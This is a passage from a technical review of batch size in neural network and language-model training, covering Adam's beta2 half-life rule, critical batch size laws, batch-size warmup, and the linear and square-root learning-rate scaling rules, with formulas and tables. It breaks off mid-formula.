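The network trained with batches of 16,384 fitted its training data better than the one trained with batches of 2,048, but did worse on new images. Too little training can't explain that, and Smith and colleagues confirmed that stopping earlier did not help. This is good evidence that gradient noise can improve a model. But performance on new images fell only with batches above 8,192 examples, far beyond the limit of 32. The researchers also kept momentum and regularization fixed, so a remedy such as label smoothing might have prevented the drop.

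That experiment repeated its training data many times. At a batch size of 16,384, the network saw each of the 50,000 images about 3,200 times, so it had ample opportunity to memorize them. Large language models usually see most of their data only once or a few times, so there is much less memorization for noise to prevent. Marek and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Vyas and colleagues, which argued that small-batch noise does not help in a single pass through the data the way it does over many passes.

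When a language model is trained on repeated data, the effect of batch size can depend on Adam's settings. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) trained a model on a small text dataset until it overfitted, using several values of $\beta_1$. The relation between $\beta_1$ and the best validation perplexity largely reversed as the batch grew. A comparison of batch sizes at a single $\beta_1$ could therefore favour either small or large batches, depending on the value chosen.

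Shallue and colleagues tested only SGD and its momentum variants, while most language models are trained with AdamW. Their transformers were also small by present standards and were trained on single sentences cut off at 64 tokens. They acknowledge that they chose the search ranges by hand and judged each batch size by its best run, which does not show how many of the other runs reached the target.

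### Language models with a batch of one

Marek and colleagues filled some of these gaps by training language models with Adam and other optimizers at batch sizes from 4,096 sequences down to one. Earlier papers and practitioner guides had reported loss spikes and poor results with small batches. Marek and colleagues suspected that the cause was $\beta_2$, which sets how long past batches influence Adam's running average of squared gradients. Most people leave it at about 0.95 whatever the batch size.

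The half-life of that average is the number of steps $n$ after which a gradient's contribution has halved, so $\beta_2^n = 1/2$. For $\beta_2 = 0.95$,

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.95} \approx 13.5 \text{ steps}$$

With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, 13.5 steps cover about 7.1 million tokens. With one sequence per batch, they cover only about 14,000. Keeping the half-life at 7.1 million tokens takes 512 times as many steps, or about 6,900, which requires

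$$\beta_2^* = 0.95^{1/512} \approx 0.9999$$

With a batch size of one, Adam's running average of squared gradients covers 512 times as much data at a decay rate of 0.9999 as at 0.95. At 0.95 it covers only 14,000 tokens, which makes it noisy. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so a weight that happened to have small gradients recently can get a much larger step than it should. This is a plausible reason for the spikes, although Marek and colleagues say they have no theory of why a half-life fixed in tokens works across model sizes.

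Their most thorough test of the idea used a model with 30 million parameters and more than 6,800 runs of 600 million tokens each. They tuned the learning rate, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ together at every batch size. All four optimizers reached their lowest loss at the smallest batch size and did worse as the batch grew. Some of this worsening was inevitable under a fixed token budget, because a run with 4,096 sequences per batch has only 286 steps. Even SGD without momentum, which usually trains language models badly, was competitive at a batch size of one.

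Small batches also worked well across a wider range of settings. A batch size of one gave nearly the best loss across the whole range of learning rates and betas in the search, while errors of the same size did much more harm with large batches. Shallue and colleagues had similarly found that the region of good settings for transformers shrank as the batch grew when the amount of data was fixed, although it expanded when the number of steps was fixed. A team that can't do much tuning therefore has a reason to prefer small batches, but only if data or compute limits its training.

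The results for larger models are less clear. Marek and colleagues found that, with 124 million parameters and 2.5 billion tokens, Adam with one sequence per batch matched AdamW with 512 when they tuned the learning rate for each. With 1.3 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, the batch of one did better, but the large-batch baseline used GPT-3's published settings without tuning. Wen and colleagues had found that those settings made a weak baseline for a smaller model. The larger comparison also included only 11 runs. The tuned comparison, which showed a tie, is more reliable.

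*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) extends that comparison to larger batches, with almost the same model size and token budget. With the learning rate retuned at each batch size, AdamW reached a loss of 3.370 at half a million tokens per batch, about the size of the 512-sequence batch. The loss rose to 3.465 at one million tokens and 3.956 at two million. The two larger sizes had only one seed each, but the 0.59 gap between half a million and two million tokens is far too large to be seed noise. The two studies together fit the pattern that Shallue and colleagues found with other optimizers, where quality on a fixed amount of data stays level until some batch size and then falls.

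How fast quality falls as batches grow depends on the optimizer. FOAM, which the same paper introduces, lost only 0.055 between half a million and two million tokens per batch. The paper reports retuning only the learning rate, so some of AdamW's larger drop may come from other settings. For example, the half-life rule would change a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 at half a million tokens to 0.81 at two million.

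Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tested the $\beta_2$ rule independently. They tuned a language model at 128,000 tokens per batch, then compared 216 combinations of ways to convert the settings to batches of up to two million tokens. The best combination overall held the half-life of $\beta_2$ fixed in tokens and left $\beta_1$ unchanged, as Marek and colleagues recommend. This only partly supports the rule, because AdamW trained just the embeddings and a few other parts of the model, while Muon trained the rest. On an image task, the best combination left $\beta_2$ unchanged.

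Dang and colleagues also compared five optimizers, retuning each at every batch size on 1.7 billion tokens. Soap was best up to one million tokens per batch, but at two million it came third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. A ranking of optimizers at one batch size therefore may not hold at another, even with thorough tuning.

### The case against gradient accumulation

Many people use gradient accumulation because they believe large batches are safer. When a large batch doesn't fit in memory, they process it in pieces, add up the gradients and then update the weights once. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) did this to reproduce a published run that had used 524,288 tokens per batch. Its three GPUs could together process 57 sequences at a time, so it added up the gradients from nine rounds for each update, which gave a batch of 525,312 tokens. That makes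 sense when the aim is to match an earlier run, but a team free to choose its batch size could update after every round and take nine times as many steps for almost the same computation.

Marek and colleagues advise most people against gradient accumulation. If small batches give equally good models, accumulation brings no benefit on a single device and needs extra memory for the summed gradients. For a 13-billion-parameter model, they calculated that a 40-gigabyte GPU has no room for those gradients or for Adam's running averages. Training fits if the batch is small and the optimizer is either plain SGD or Adafactor, a variant of Adam that stores far less.

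They advise using the smallest batch that keeps the hardware at full speed, which usually means at least several hundred tokens per device. They don't recommend a batch of one, because batches of one or two sequences cut hardware utilization by roughly 30 to 70% in their runs. They make an exception for training on several devices that each hold a copy of the model, because the devices have to exchange gradients before every update. If the connection between them is slow, gradient accumulation saves time by making updates less frequent.

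*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) already adopts this view, citing Marek and colleagues for its choice of 32 sequences per batch, about 65,000 tokens, in its main experiments.

### A recent sweep at one learning rate

*Neurograf v1* fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow instructions, using the same learning rate for batch sizes from 4 to 256. The loss was lowest at 64, about 0.41 higher at 256 and about 0.62 higher at 4. The sweep found a useful setting, but it didn't isolate the effect of batch size because the learning rate wasn't tuned for each one.

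These differences are huge, but batch size may not have caused them. The learning rate may have been far too high for the run with a batch size of 4, which made 64 times as many updates as the run with a batch size of 256. The paper therefore treats 64 as the best only among the combinations it tested.

The learning-rate sweep had a related problem. It used a batch of 256, and the highest rate gave the best result. The paper notes that a high rate may have partly made up for the small number of updates. The final models then used a batch of 64 with that highest rate, although the batch-size sweep had tested 64 only at 60% of that rate. Training was still stable enough to produce working assistants. Testing three batch sizes at each of three learning rates would have taken nine runs and shown whether the two winning values worked well together.

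### When each rule holds

When data or compute is fixed, small batches give better models than batches beyond the end of perfect scaling, a point that depends on the model and optimizer. Small batches can also help when a model sees the same data hundreds of times, although data augmentation or label smoothing may work as well. If time is the limit and hardware is plentiful, a larger batch usually gives a better model.

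The warning about instability applies to someone who shrinks the batch without changing Adam's other settings. A small batch with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and a learning rate chosen for a large batch may well fail. In experiments on language models of up to 124 million parameters, small batches did as well as large ones when $\beta_2$ was converted and the learning rate retuned. At 1.3 billion parameters, the evidence is a few runs compared with an untuned baseline. None of these studies compared a batch of one with a tuned large batch when training a model of that size or larger from scratch.

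## How large a batch can get before it wastes data

Godbole and colleagues recommend using the largest batch the hardware can hold. This rule works only if the hardware reaches its limit before the batch is large enough to waste data. Judging it therefore requires knowing the batch size at which waste begins and how that size changes with model size and run length.

### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish and colleagues start from a single step of plain SGD. They approximate the loss after the step by a second-order expansion and average it over random batches of size $B$:

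$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta-\eta g)] \approx L(\theta) - \eta\lVert G\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(G^\top H G + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

Here $G$ is the true gradient, $g$ is its estimate from the batch, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of gradients from single examples. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss. The term with $\eta$ is the gain from moving downhill, and the term with $\eta^2$ is the penalty for overshooting. Part of that penalty comes from noise in $g$ and shrinks as the batch grows.

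Minimizing over $\eta$ gives the best learning rate and the drop in loss that it produces:

$$\eta_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad \Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top H G}$$

The values $\eta_{\max}$ and $\Delta L_{\max}$ are for a noiseless gradient, and $B_{\text{noise}}$ is the gradient noise scale. When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step. When the batch equals the noise scale, a step makes half the maximum progress. At nine times the noise scale, a step makes 90% of the maximum progress, so increasing the batch further can add at most the remaining 10%.

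Using the Hessian takes a lot of computation, so McCandlish and colleagues mostly use a simpler version of the noise scale, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/\lVert G\rVert^2$, which divides the variance of single-example gradients by the squared length of the true gradient. It equals the full noise scale only if the loss curves equally in every direction. They call this assumption unrealistic, but found that the two versions usually differed by a small constant factor.

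### Trading steps for data

Suppose the noise scale stayed constant during a run. If noiseless gradients would reach the target loss in $S_{\min}$ steps, a batch of size $B$ needs

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_{\text{noise}}}{B}\right), \qquad D = BS = S_{\min}\,(B + B_{\text{noise}})$$

As the batch shrinks, the number of tokens $D$ approaches a minimum, $D_{\min} = S_{\min}B_{\text{noise}}$. Then $S/S_{\min}-1$ equals $B_{\text{noise}}/B$, $D/D_{\min}-1$ equals $B/B_{\text{noise}}$, and their product is one:

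$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{D}{D_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

In practice the noise scale grows as the loss falls. McCandlish and colleagues therefore average over the run, fit this curve to measured steps and tokens, and define the critical batch size as $D_{\min}/S_{\min}$.

For example, if reaching a target loss takes at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens, the critical batch size is one million tokens.

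| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 50,000 | 12.5 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 4 million | 12,500 | 50 billion |
| 16 million | 10,625 | 170 billion |

Raising the batch size from one million to four million tokens cuts the number of steps by 37.5% but takes 2.5 times as much data and compute. Raising it to 16 million cuts the steps by a further 15% and takes 3.4 times as much data as the four-million-token batch. The table also shows that waste begins well below the critical batch size. At the critical size, the run already uses twice the minimum data. That size is a compromise between time and compute, so a team short of compute should stay well below it.

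The curve has the same three regimes that Shallue and colleagues observed. McCandlish and colleagues tested the noise scale on eight tasks, from classifying handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2, and it predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. Useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of images to millions of game steps, so such an estimate helps someone who has no idea where to start, but it is too coarse for choosing between one million and four million tokens.

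The derivation may also not hold for language models. It assumes plain SGD, not AdamW. *Does LLM Pre-training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested second-order expansions like this one on language models of up to 787 million parameters. Over many steps, the approximation diverged at any learning rate because the loss curves downward in some directions, while the real training stayed stable. McCandlish and colleagues expand around only one step at a time, so this doesn't refute them, but it is a good reason to measure the critical batch size directly.

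### What language models need

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text and counted the steps needed to reach a target loss at each batch size. Such counts are awkward with learning-rate decay, which requires knowing in advance when the run will end, so they kept the rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights. This matched a cosine schedule in their tests. They swept the learning rate and momentum and adjusted $\beta_2$ to the batch size, though according to Bergsma and colleagues the sweep covered only the 151-million-parameter model and the other sizes reused its values.

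When Zhang and colleagues trained every model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so that larger models also trained on more data, the critical batch size grew with model size to the power 0.47. To separate the two effects, they held the data at 3.07 billion tokens, and the exponent for model size fell to 0.087. With that exponent, a model ten times as large has a critical batch size only 22% higher. They then held the model at 302 million parameters and varied the run length from about a quarter to four times the usual length. The critical batch size grew as $22.91\,D^{0.47}$ tokens, where $D$ is the number of training tokens, or about threefold for ten times the data.

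Bergsma and colleagues reached nearly the same exponent, 0.462, by a different method. They trained about 400 models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, with a decaying learning rate and weight decay tuned at most settings. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of final loss against training tokens and used it to estimate how many tokens would reach a given loss. They found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training data, whereas OpenAI had proposed in 2020 that it depends on the loss. Two groups using different data, architectures and schedules agree on this, so it is among the better-supported findings about batch size.

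Their least compute-intensive measurement used only two runs of the 3.3-billion-parameter model. One run used 4.1 million tokens per batch and reached a loss of 2.1688 after 76.5 billion tokens. The other used 8.3 million per batch and reached 2.1695 after 99.8 billion. Doubling the batch size therefore took 30% more data but 35% fewer steps to reach almost the same loss. Putting both runs into $D = D_{\min}(1+B/B_{\text{crit}})$ gives a critical batch size of about 9.4 million tokens.

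Bergsma and colleagues also checked their law against older work on LAMB, an optimizer for large batches. For the 85 billion tokens used to train BERT, an early Google language model, the law gives a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens. The LAMB team had seen no speedup when it raised the batch size from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens.

Papers define the critical batch size differently, so their numbers are not interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues mean the batch size at which a run needs 20% more data than the minimum, while McCandlish and colleagues, and Bergsma and colleagues, mean the size at which it needs 100% more. The trade-off formula makes the second size five times the first. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) takes its batch sizes from Zhang and colleagues' law, subtracts 20% for safety and rounds down to a power of two.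 Even with that margin, the formula implies that its runs need roughly 8 to 16% more data than runs with very small batches. The paper also applies the law to runs of up to 152 billion tokens, about six times as long as the longest run used to fit it.

These laws make it possible to test the rule about filling the hardware. For a run that needs at least 100 billion tokens, the law from Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens. The three GPUs in the previous section's small reproduction held about 58,000 tokens at a time. It would take roughly 600 such GPUs to reach the critical size, and roughly 60 to reach the size at which a run needs 10% more data. A small group training for that long can therefore follow the rule safely, but a large lab would waste data. The rule is riskier in short runs, because the critical size is smaller when there is less training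 data.

### Measuring it during a run

A single critical batch size for a whole run doesn't show whether the value changes during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it at different points in the training of two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters. They started runs of two billion tokens from saved checkpoints, several from each, with the batch size multiplied by $k$ and the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch whose smoothed loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

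The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 16.8 million tokens. The curves for the two models looked alike, which agrees with the finding that model size matters little. Merrill and colleagues also computed the simplified noise scale at the same checkpoints. It was several orders of magnitude too low, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend as the critical batch size. A team that had set its batch size by the noise scale would have trained far more slowly than necessary.

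The levelling-off is less certain than the early rise, because a tolerance of 0.01 is loose late in training. If loss falls with tokens to the power −0.05, going from 300 to 302 billion tokens lowers a loss of 2.5 by less than 0.001, so a branch that learned nothing in those two billion tokens would still pass the test. The late measurements therefore show which batches visibly harm training, but give little information about how much data they waste. A true plateau would also be hard to reconcile with a critical size that keeps growing as $D^{0.47}$, and Merrill and colleagues leave open whether the two are compatible.

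### Batch-size warmup

If only small batches are efficient at the start, a team can begin with a small batch and enlarge it during training, which is called batch-size warmup. Merrill and colleagues tried this on the one-billion-parameter OLMo model, doubling the batch twice to reach 4,096 documents by 503 billion tokens. The full run took 43% fewer steps than the original and ended with a slightly lower loss. It is better evidence than the short branches because any harm from the larger batches had time to show.

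Large labs had adopted the practice before that. DeepSeek-V3's batch grew fivefold, from 12.6 million to 62.9 million tokens. Training on a trillion tokens takes about 79,000 steps at the starting size and about 16,000 at the final size. DeepSeek-V2's batch grew fourfold and MiniMax-01's eightfold.

The Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, has since used a longer schedule. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active for each token. Its batch grew from one million to 25 million tokens in six jumps over a run of about 2.07 trillion tokens. The last three jumps came at about 409 billion, 777 billion and 1.375 trillion tokens. From the first of these three jumps to the end, the run took about 105,000 steps, compared with the 264,000 it would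 have taken at a constant batch of 6.3 million tokens. This single run shows that such a schedule works at scale, but not whether the larger batches raised the final loss.

Batch-size warmup may improve the model as well as save time. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, a companion to the learning-rate paper that compared fitted laws with muP, raised the batch from two million tokens to four, five and then six million at intervals of 125 billion tokens. The training loss of their mixture-of-experts model stayed below that of a run with a fixed batch of four million. Over 500 billion tokens, this schedule takes more steps than the fixed batch, about 140,000 against 125,000.

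However, both runs kept the learning rate constant up to the point of comparison. Enlarging the batch at a constant rate reduces the noise in each update, much as lowering the rate does, so the lead might shrink once both runs decay their rates.

The same paper argues that the trade-off formula fails during the constant phase of a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The formula implies that a larger batch always needs more data to reach a given loss. This held at first in the paper's experiments, but then the loss curves crossed and the smaller batches needed more data. However, the experiments used the same learning rate, 0.0006, for every batch size from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. A rate that suits a large batch may be too high for a small one and make its loss stop falling early. The crossing is a warning for anyone who changes the batch size alone, but it doesn't show that the formula fails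 when the learning rate is retuned.

### Whether the best batch size is one

Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that the trade-off formula conflicts with the results of AdamW sweeps. Under the formula, the data needed always falls as the batch shrinks, so the best batch size for a fixed token budget is one. The sweeps find a best batch size well above one, and it grows with the token budget.

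Bergsma and colleagues ran such a sweep with 610 million parameters and 12.1 billion tokens, tuning the weight decay at each batch size:

| Batch size (tokens) | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 129,000 | 2.579 |
| 258,000 | 2.565 |
| 516,000 | 2.563 |
| 1.03 million | 2.570 |
| 2.06 million | 2.592 |
| 4.13 million | 2.637 |
| 8.26 million | 2.733 |
| 16.5 million | 2.891 |

The optimum is near half a million tokens. A batch a quarter of that size raises the loss by 0.016, and one four times that size raises it by 0.029. Bergsma and colleagues, who kept $\beta_2$ at 0.95 throughout, were unsure why very small batches did worse and suggested that Adam's betas might need tuning too. Marek and colleagues tuned $\beta_2$ and got their best results with the smallest batch they tried, as the formula implies. So the conflict may come largely from an untuned $\beta_2$, but nobody has shown this for long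 runs.

Schaipp resolves the conflict by giving batch size and number of steps separate terms in a formula for the loss:

$$L(N,B,S) = L_0 + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{B^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{S^{\gamma}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants to fit. A larger batch shrinks the third term but, with a fixed token budget, leaves fewer steps and so enlarges the fourth. Substituting $S = D/B$ and setting the derivative with respect to $B$ to zero gives

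$$B^* = k\,D^{\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

where $k$ is a constant that satisfies $k^{\beta+\gamma} = b\beta/(c\gamma)$. The best batch size therefore grows with the data and doesn't depend on the model. Schaipp fitted the law to the public runs behind Step Law, taking the best learning rate at each setting, and got $0.667\,D^{0.566}$. Step Law itself is $0.58\,D^{0.571}$. The fit needs far fewer runs, because it can also use those with poor batch sizes.

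The three-term law describes the optimum better than the loss. Its fitted $L_0$ is practically zero, although no model can predict text perfectly, and its predicted losses are off for the shortest and longest runs. The batch-size term also never shrinks with more steps. With the fitted constants, the loss of a model trained on batches of 33,000 tokens would stay about 0.44 higher than that of one trained on batches of a million, however long both trained. This is implausible because a long run can use a lower learning rate to reduce the noise. For a run of 600 million tokens, the length Marek and colleagues used, the law gives a best batch of about 62,000 tokens, but they got their best results with a single sequence.

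Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, predict loss from the same three quantities. They treat training as SGD on an idealized quadratic loss, with noise that shrinks as the batch grows. They tested the predictions on runs left out of the fit, which used up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs, and the settings they chose with the model were close to the best. This is a stricter test than most fitted laws have passed, but their largest runs took about $6\times10^{19}$ floating-point operations, less than 1/3,000 of the compute used to train SmolLM3.

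### Three laws at 10 trillion tokens

Schaipp also lists earlier laws for the optimal batch size. Bergsma and colleagues state theirs in sequences, so the values below assume 2,048 tokens per sequence.

| Law | Optimal batch size (tokens) | At 100 billion tokens | At 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step Law | $0.58\,D^{0.571}$ | 1.1 million | 15 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues | $0.0306 \times 2{,}048 \times D^{0.383}$ | 1.0 million | 6 million |
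| DeepSeek LLM | $0.086\,D^{0.688}$ | 3.2 million | 76 million |

At 100 billion tokens, Step Law and the law from Bergsma and colleagues predict almost the same optimal batch size. At 10 trillion, their predictions differ by a factor of 2.6, and the largest prediction from the three laws is nearly 13 times the smallest. Schaipp estimates that batch sizes within a fourfold range, from roughly half to double the optimum, waste at most 5% of compute. At 10 trillion tokens, no single batch size would fall within that range for all three laws.

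Part of the spread comes from how Schaipp converted DeepSeek's law. DeepSeek fitted batch size to compute, and Schaipp rewrote the law in tokens by assuming that model size grows with the data in DeepSeek's recommended proportion. At 10 trillion tokens, the model would have nearly 900 billion parameters. For a model with three billion parameters and the same data, the original formula gives a batch size of about 12 million tokens, between the values from the other two laws. The same assumption explains why the batch size at 100 billion tokens of data is 3.2 million here, but was 1.8 million for a model with one billion parameters. If model size hardly affects the best batch size, as the other two groups found, a law based on compute will be misleading whenever a team trains a small model for unusually long.

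The rest of the spread comes from small differences in the exponent, which the data constrain only weakly. When Schaipp fitted a simple power law to all the Step Law runs, the exponent was 0.584. Leaving out the longest runs at each model size lowered it to 0.468. The two fits differ by about 40% at 100 billion tokens, but at 10 trillion they give batch sizes of 18 million and 8 million tokens. The Step Law runs used at most 100 billion training tokens and batches of at most 4.2 million, so a prediction for 10 trillion tokens extrapolates to 100 times the length of the longest run. For a small model trained for that long, a batch of about 10 million tokens would be within a factor of two of all three answers.

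## Whether the learning rate should rise with the batch size

A team that enlarges its batch but keeps the same token budget takes fewer steps, so the learning rate it tuned for the smaller batch may now be too low. Many teams rescale the old rate instead of tuning it again. When the batch grows by a factor of $k$, the linear rule multiplies the learning rate by $k$, and the square-root rule multiplies it by $\sqrt{k}$. For a batch 16 times as large, the resulting rates differ by a factor of four. Both rules rest on assumptions that don't always hold.

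### The linear rule

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, made the linear rule popular. They compare $k$ small steps of plain SGD with one large step. If $g_j(\theta)$ is the gradient from small batch $j$, then $k$ small steps at learning rate $\eta$ lead from $\theta_t$ to

$$\theta_{t+k} = \theta_t - \eta\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} g_j(\theta_{t+j})$$

One step on all $k$ batches together, at a learning rate of $\eta'$, leads to

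$$\theta' = \theta_t - \frac{\eta'}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} g_j(\theta_t)$$

If the gradients barely change over the $k$ small steps, those steps and the single large step end at the same point when $\eta' = k\eta$. Goyal and colleagues call this a strong assumption. It fails early in training, when the network changes quickly, and it must fail at any stage if $k$ is large enough.

"Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD: Training ImageNet in 1 Hour" tested the rule that the learning rate should rise in proportion to the batch size by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using SGD with momentum. Every run lasted 90 epochs, so training with a batch of 8,192 images took 1/32 as many steps as training with a batch of 256.

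| Batch size | Learning rate | Rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | Baseline | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Linear, with a gradual warmup | 23.74% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Linear, without warmup | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Linear, after five epochs at 0.1 | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 | Square root, with a gradual warmup | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | Unchanged | 41.67% |

The linear rule nearly matched the baseline, but only with a warmup that raised the learning rate gradually over five epochs. A sudden jump from 0.1 to 3.2 was worse than no warmup.

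Goyal and colleagues also tried half and double the chosen rate at both batch sizes, and both changes gave worse results. Fitting a parabola to the three errors at each batch size gives a best rate of about 0.12 for the small batch and 3.5 for the large one, a ratio of about 28, close to the 32 that the rule predicts. The estimate is rough because runs with different seeds varied by about 0.1 percentage points, but it is much better evidence for the rule than showing only that a rate scaled by the rule trains well.

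The error stayed level for batches of 64 to 8,192 images and then rose, and training diverged beyond 65,536 images. The formula from McCandlish and colleagues implies such a limit, since the best learning rate for SGD grows in proportion to the batch size only while the batch is well below the gradient noise scale.

Other networks reached the limit at smaller batch sizes. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that AlexNet, an older image classifier, was hard to train with batches above about 2,000 because the higher learning rates made it diverge. The linear rule worked much better for networks with batch normalization, such as ResNet-50.

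### The square-root rule

Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, gives a simple argument for scaling the learning rate $\eta$ with the square root of the batch size $B$. The variance of one SGD step is $\eta^2\Sigma/B$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of single-example gradients. Multiplying $B$ by $k$ therefore leaves the variance unchanged if $\eta$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{k}$.

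Krizhevsky then found that the linear rule worked better for batches of 128 to 1,024 images, and wrote, "I can't explain this discrepancy between theory and practice". The note reports results only for the linear rule, and the error under that rule rose from 42.33% to 43.28% over that range.

Adding up the variance over the same amount of data removes the discrepancy, because a batch $k$ times as large takes $1/k$ as many steps. The square-root rule then divides the total variance by $k$ and the average distance covered by $\sqrt{k}$, while the linear rule preserves both. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, say that for a few years people wrongly believed theory supported the square-root rule for SGD.

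For Adam, they derive the square-root rule from the same requirement. Suppose one weight's gradient has a constant mean $\bar g$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$. Adam divides each step by the root of the average squared gradient, about $\sqrt{\bar g^2+\sigma^2}$. If noise dominates, this is about $\sigma$, and after $S$ steps the weight has moved by

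$$\text{mean} \approx -\frac{S\eta\,\bar g}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{variance} \approx S\eta^2$$

Multiplying the batch by $k$ divides $S$ by $k$ and $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{k}$. Both quantities stay the same if $\eta$ grows by $\sqrt{k}$. The square root comes from Adam's division. A larger batch has less noise, so the divisor is smaller and each step is longer even at the same learning rate.

When the batch size is multiplied by $k$, the full rule also multiplies $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ by $k$ and divides $\epsilon$ by $\sqrt{k}$. A $\beta_1$ of 0.9 becomes 0.6 for a batch four times as large and zero for one ten times as large. Beyond that it would be negative, so the rule can't apply to large increases in batch size from the usual settings.

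Malladi and colleagues tested the rule on image classifiers and language models. On a small image dataset, raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 images reduced accuracy by at most 3%. In larger experiments, small and large batches differed by at most 1.5% in accuracy for images and 0.5 in perplexity for text. At a perplexity of 20, for example, a difference of 0.5 is about 0.025 in loss, or 0.8%, which is three times the 0.25% that DeepSeek accepted as near-optimal. These comparisons show that performance roughly held up, but not that the rule gave the best learning rate for the larger batch.

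### Early evidence against both rules

Shallue and colleagues retuned at every batch size, so they could compare the rules with measured optima. The best effective learning rate usually rose with the batch size, but it didn't always follow a linear or square-root rule, and for some workloads it fell at large batch sizes. For a transformer trained with momentum, the best adjustment was to raise the momentum and keep the learning rate constant or lower it, which rules that hold momentum fixed exclude.

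They also point out that converting the learning rate from one batch size to another can distort research on batch size. Several studies had tuned the learning rate at the smallest batch, converted it for the others and concluded that small batches were better, but a poor conversion would have produced the same result.

Shallue and colleagues did not test Adam, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling*, did. (This is a group at Tencent, not the one that fitted Step Law.) They treat Adam as an optimizer that moves every weight by $\eta$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. With a small batch, noise often flips the sign. A larger batch makes the signs more reliable, so each step makes more progress, but it also makes the weights move together more consistently and overshoot together. Progress grows in proportion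 to the reliability of the signs, and this part of the overshoot grows with its square. The best learning rate is therefore

$$\eta_{\text{opt}}(B) = \frac{2\,\eta_{\max}}{\sqrt{B_{\text{noise}}/B}+\sqrt{B/B_{\text{noise}}}}$$

Well below the noise scale $B_{\text{noise}}$, the formula reduces to the square-root rule. The best rate peaks when the batch size equals the noise scale, then falls to 80% of the peak at four times the noise scale and 47% at 16 times. The formula no longer applies to much larger batches. In the paper's derivation for those batches, the best rate settles at a value above zero.

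The experiments covered grids of batch sizes and learning rates on two image classifiers and two language models, with 10 to 100 random seeds per setting. As predicted, the best learning rate rose with batch size to a peak and then fell, and the peak moved to larger batches as training went on. The repeated seeds make this good evidence that the best rate under Adam can fall as the batch grows. But the derivation maximizes the progress of a single step, and the experiments compared how quickly runs reached a given training loss, not how good the final model was after a full schedule. The largest runs took 11 hours on one GPU.

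### 216 rules on a language model

In October 2026, Dang and colleagues published the most thorough test of conversions so far. Malladi, one of the three authors, had earlier co-written the derivation of the square-root rule for Adam.

The language model was trained on 1.7 billion tokens, with Muon for the weight matrices and AdamW for the rest. Its settings were converted from 128,000 tokens per batch to 256,000, 512,000, one million and two million. The learning rate for the matrices, the learning rates for the rest and the matrices' weight decay could each be kept fixed, multiplied by $\sqrt{k}$ or multiplied by $k$. Each of three averaging coefficients could also be kept or converted, which makes $3^3 \times 2^3 = 216$ possible rules.

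For comparison, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-5M, a dataset large enough to use each image only once. Here they also converted the second weight decay, which gave 648 rules, and tested batches of 64 to 4,096 images, starting from settings tuned at 256. In both experiments they retuned all the settings at larger batch sizes to measure how much performance each conversion lost.

Two of the candidate rules came from theory. One matches the random path of training, as in the arguments above, and for Muon it gives the linear rule with less momentum. The other starts from an upper limit on how far training can be from a point where it stops improving. With $D$ training tokens, and weight decay held fixed, that limit has the form

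$$\frac{c_1 B}{D\eta} + c_2\,\eta + \text{terms without } \eta$$

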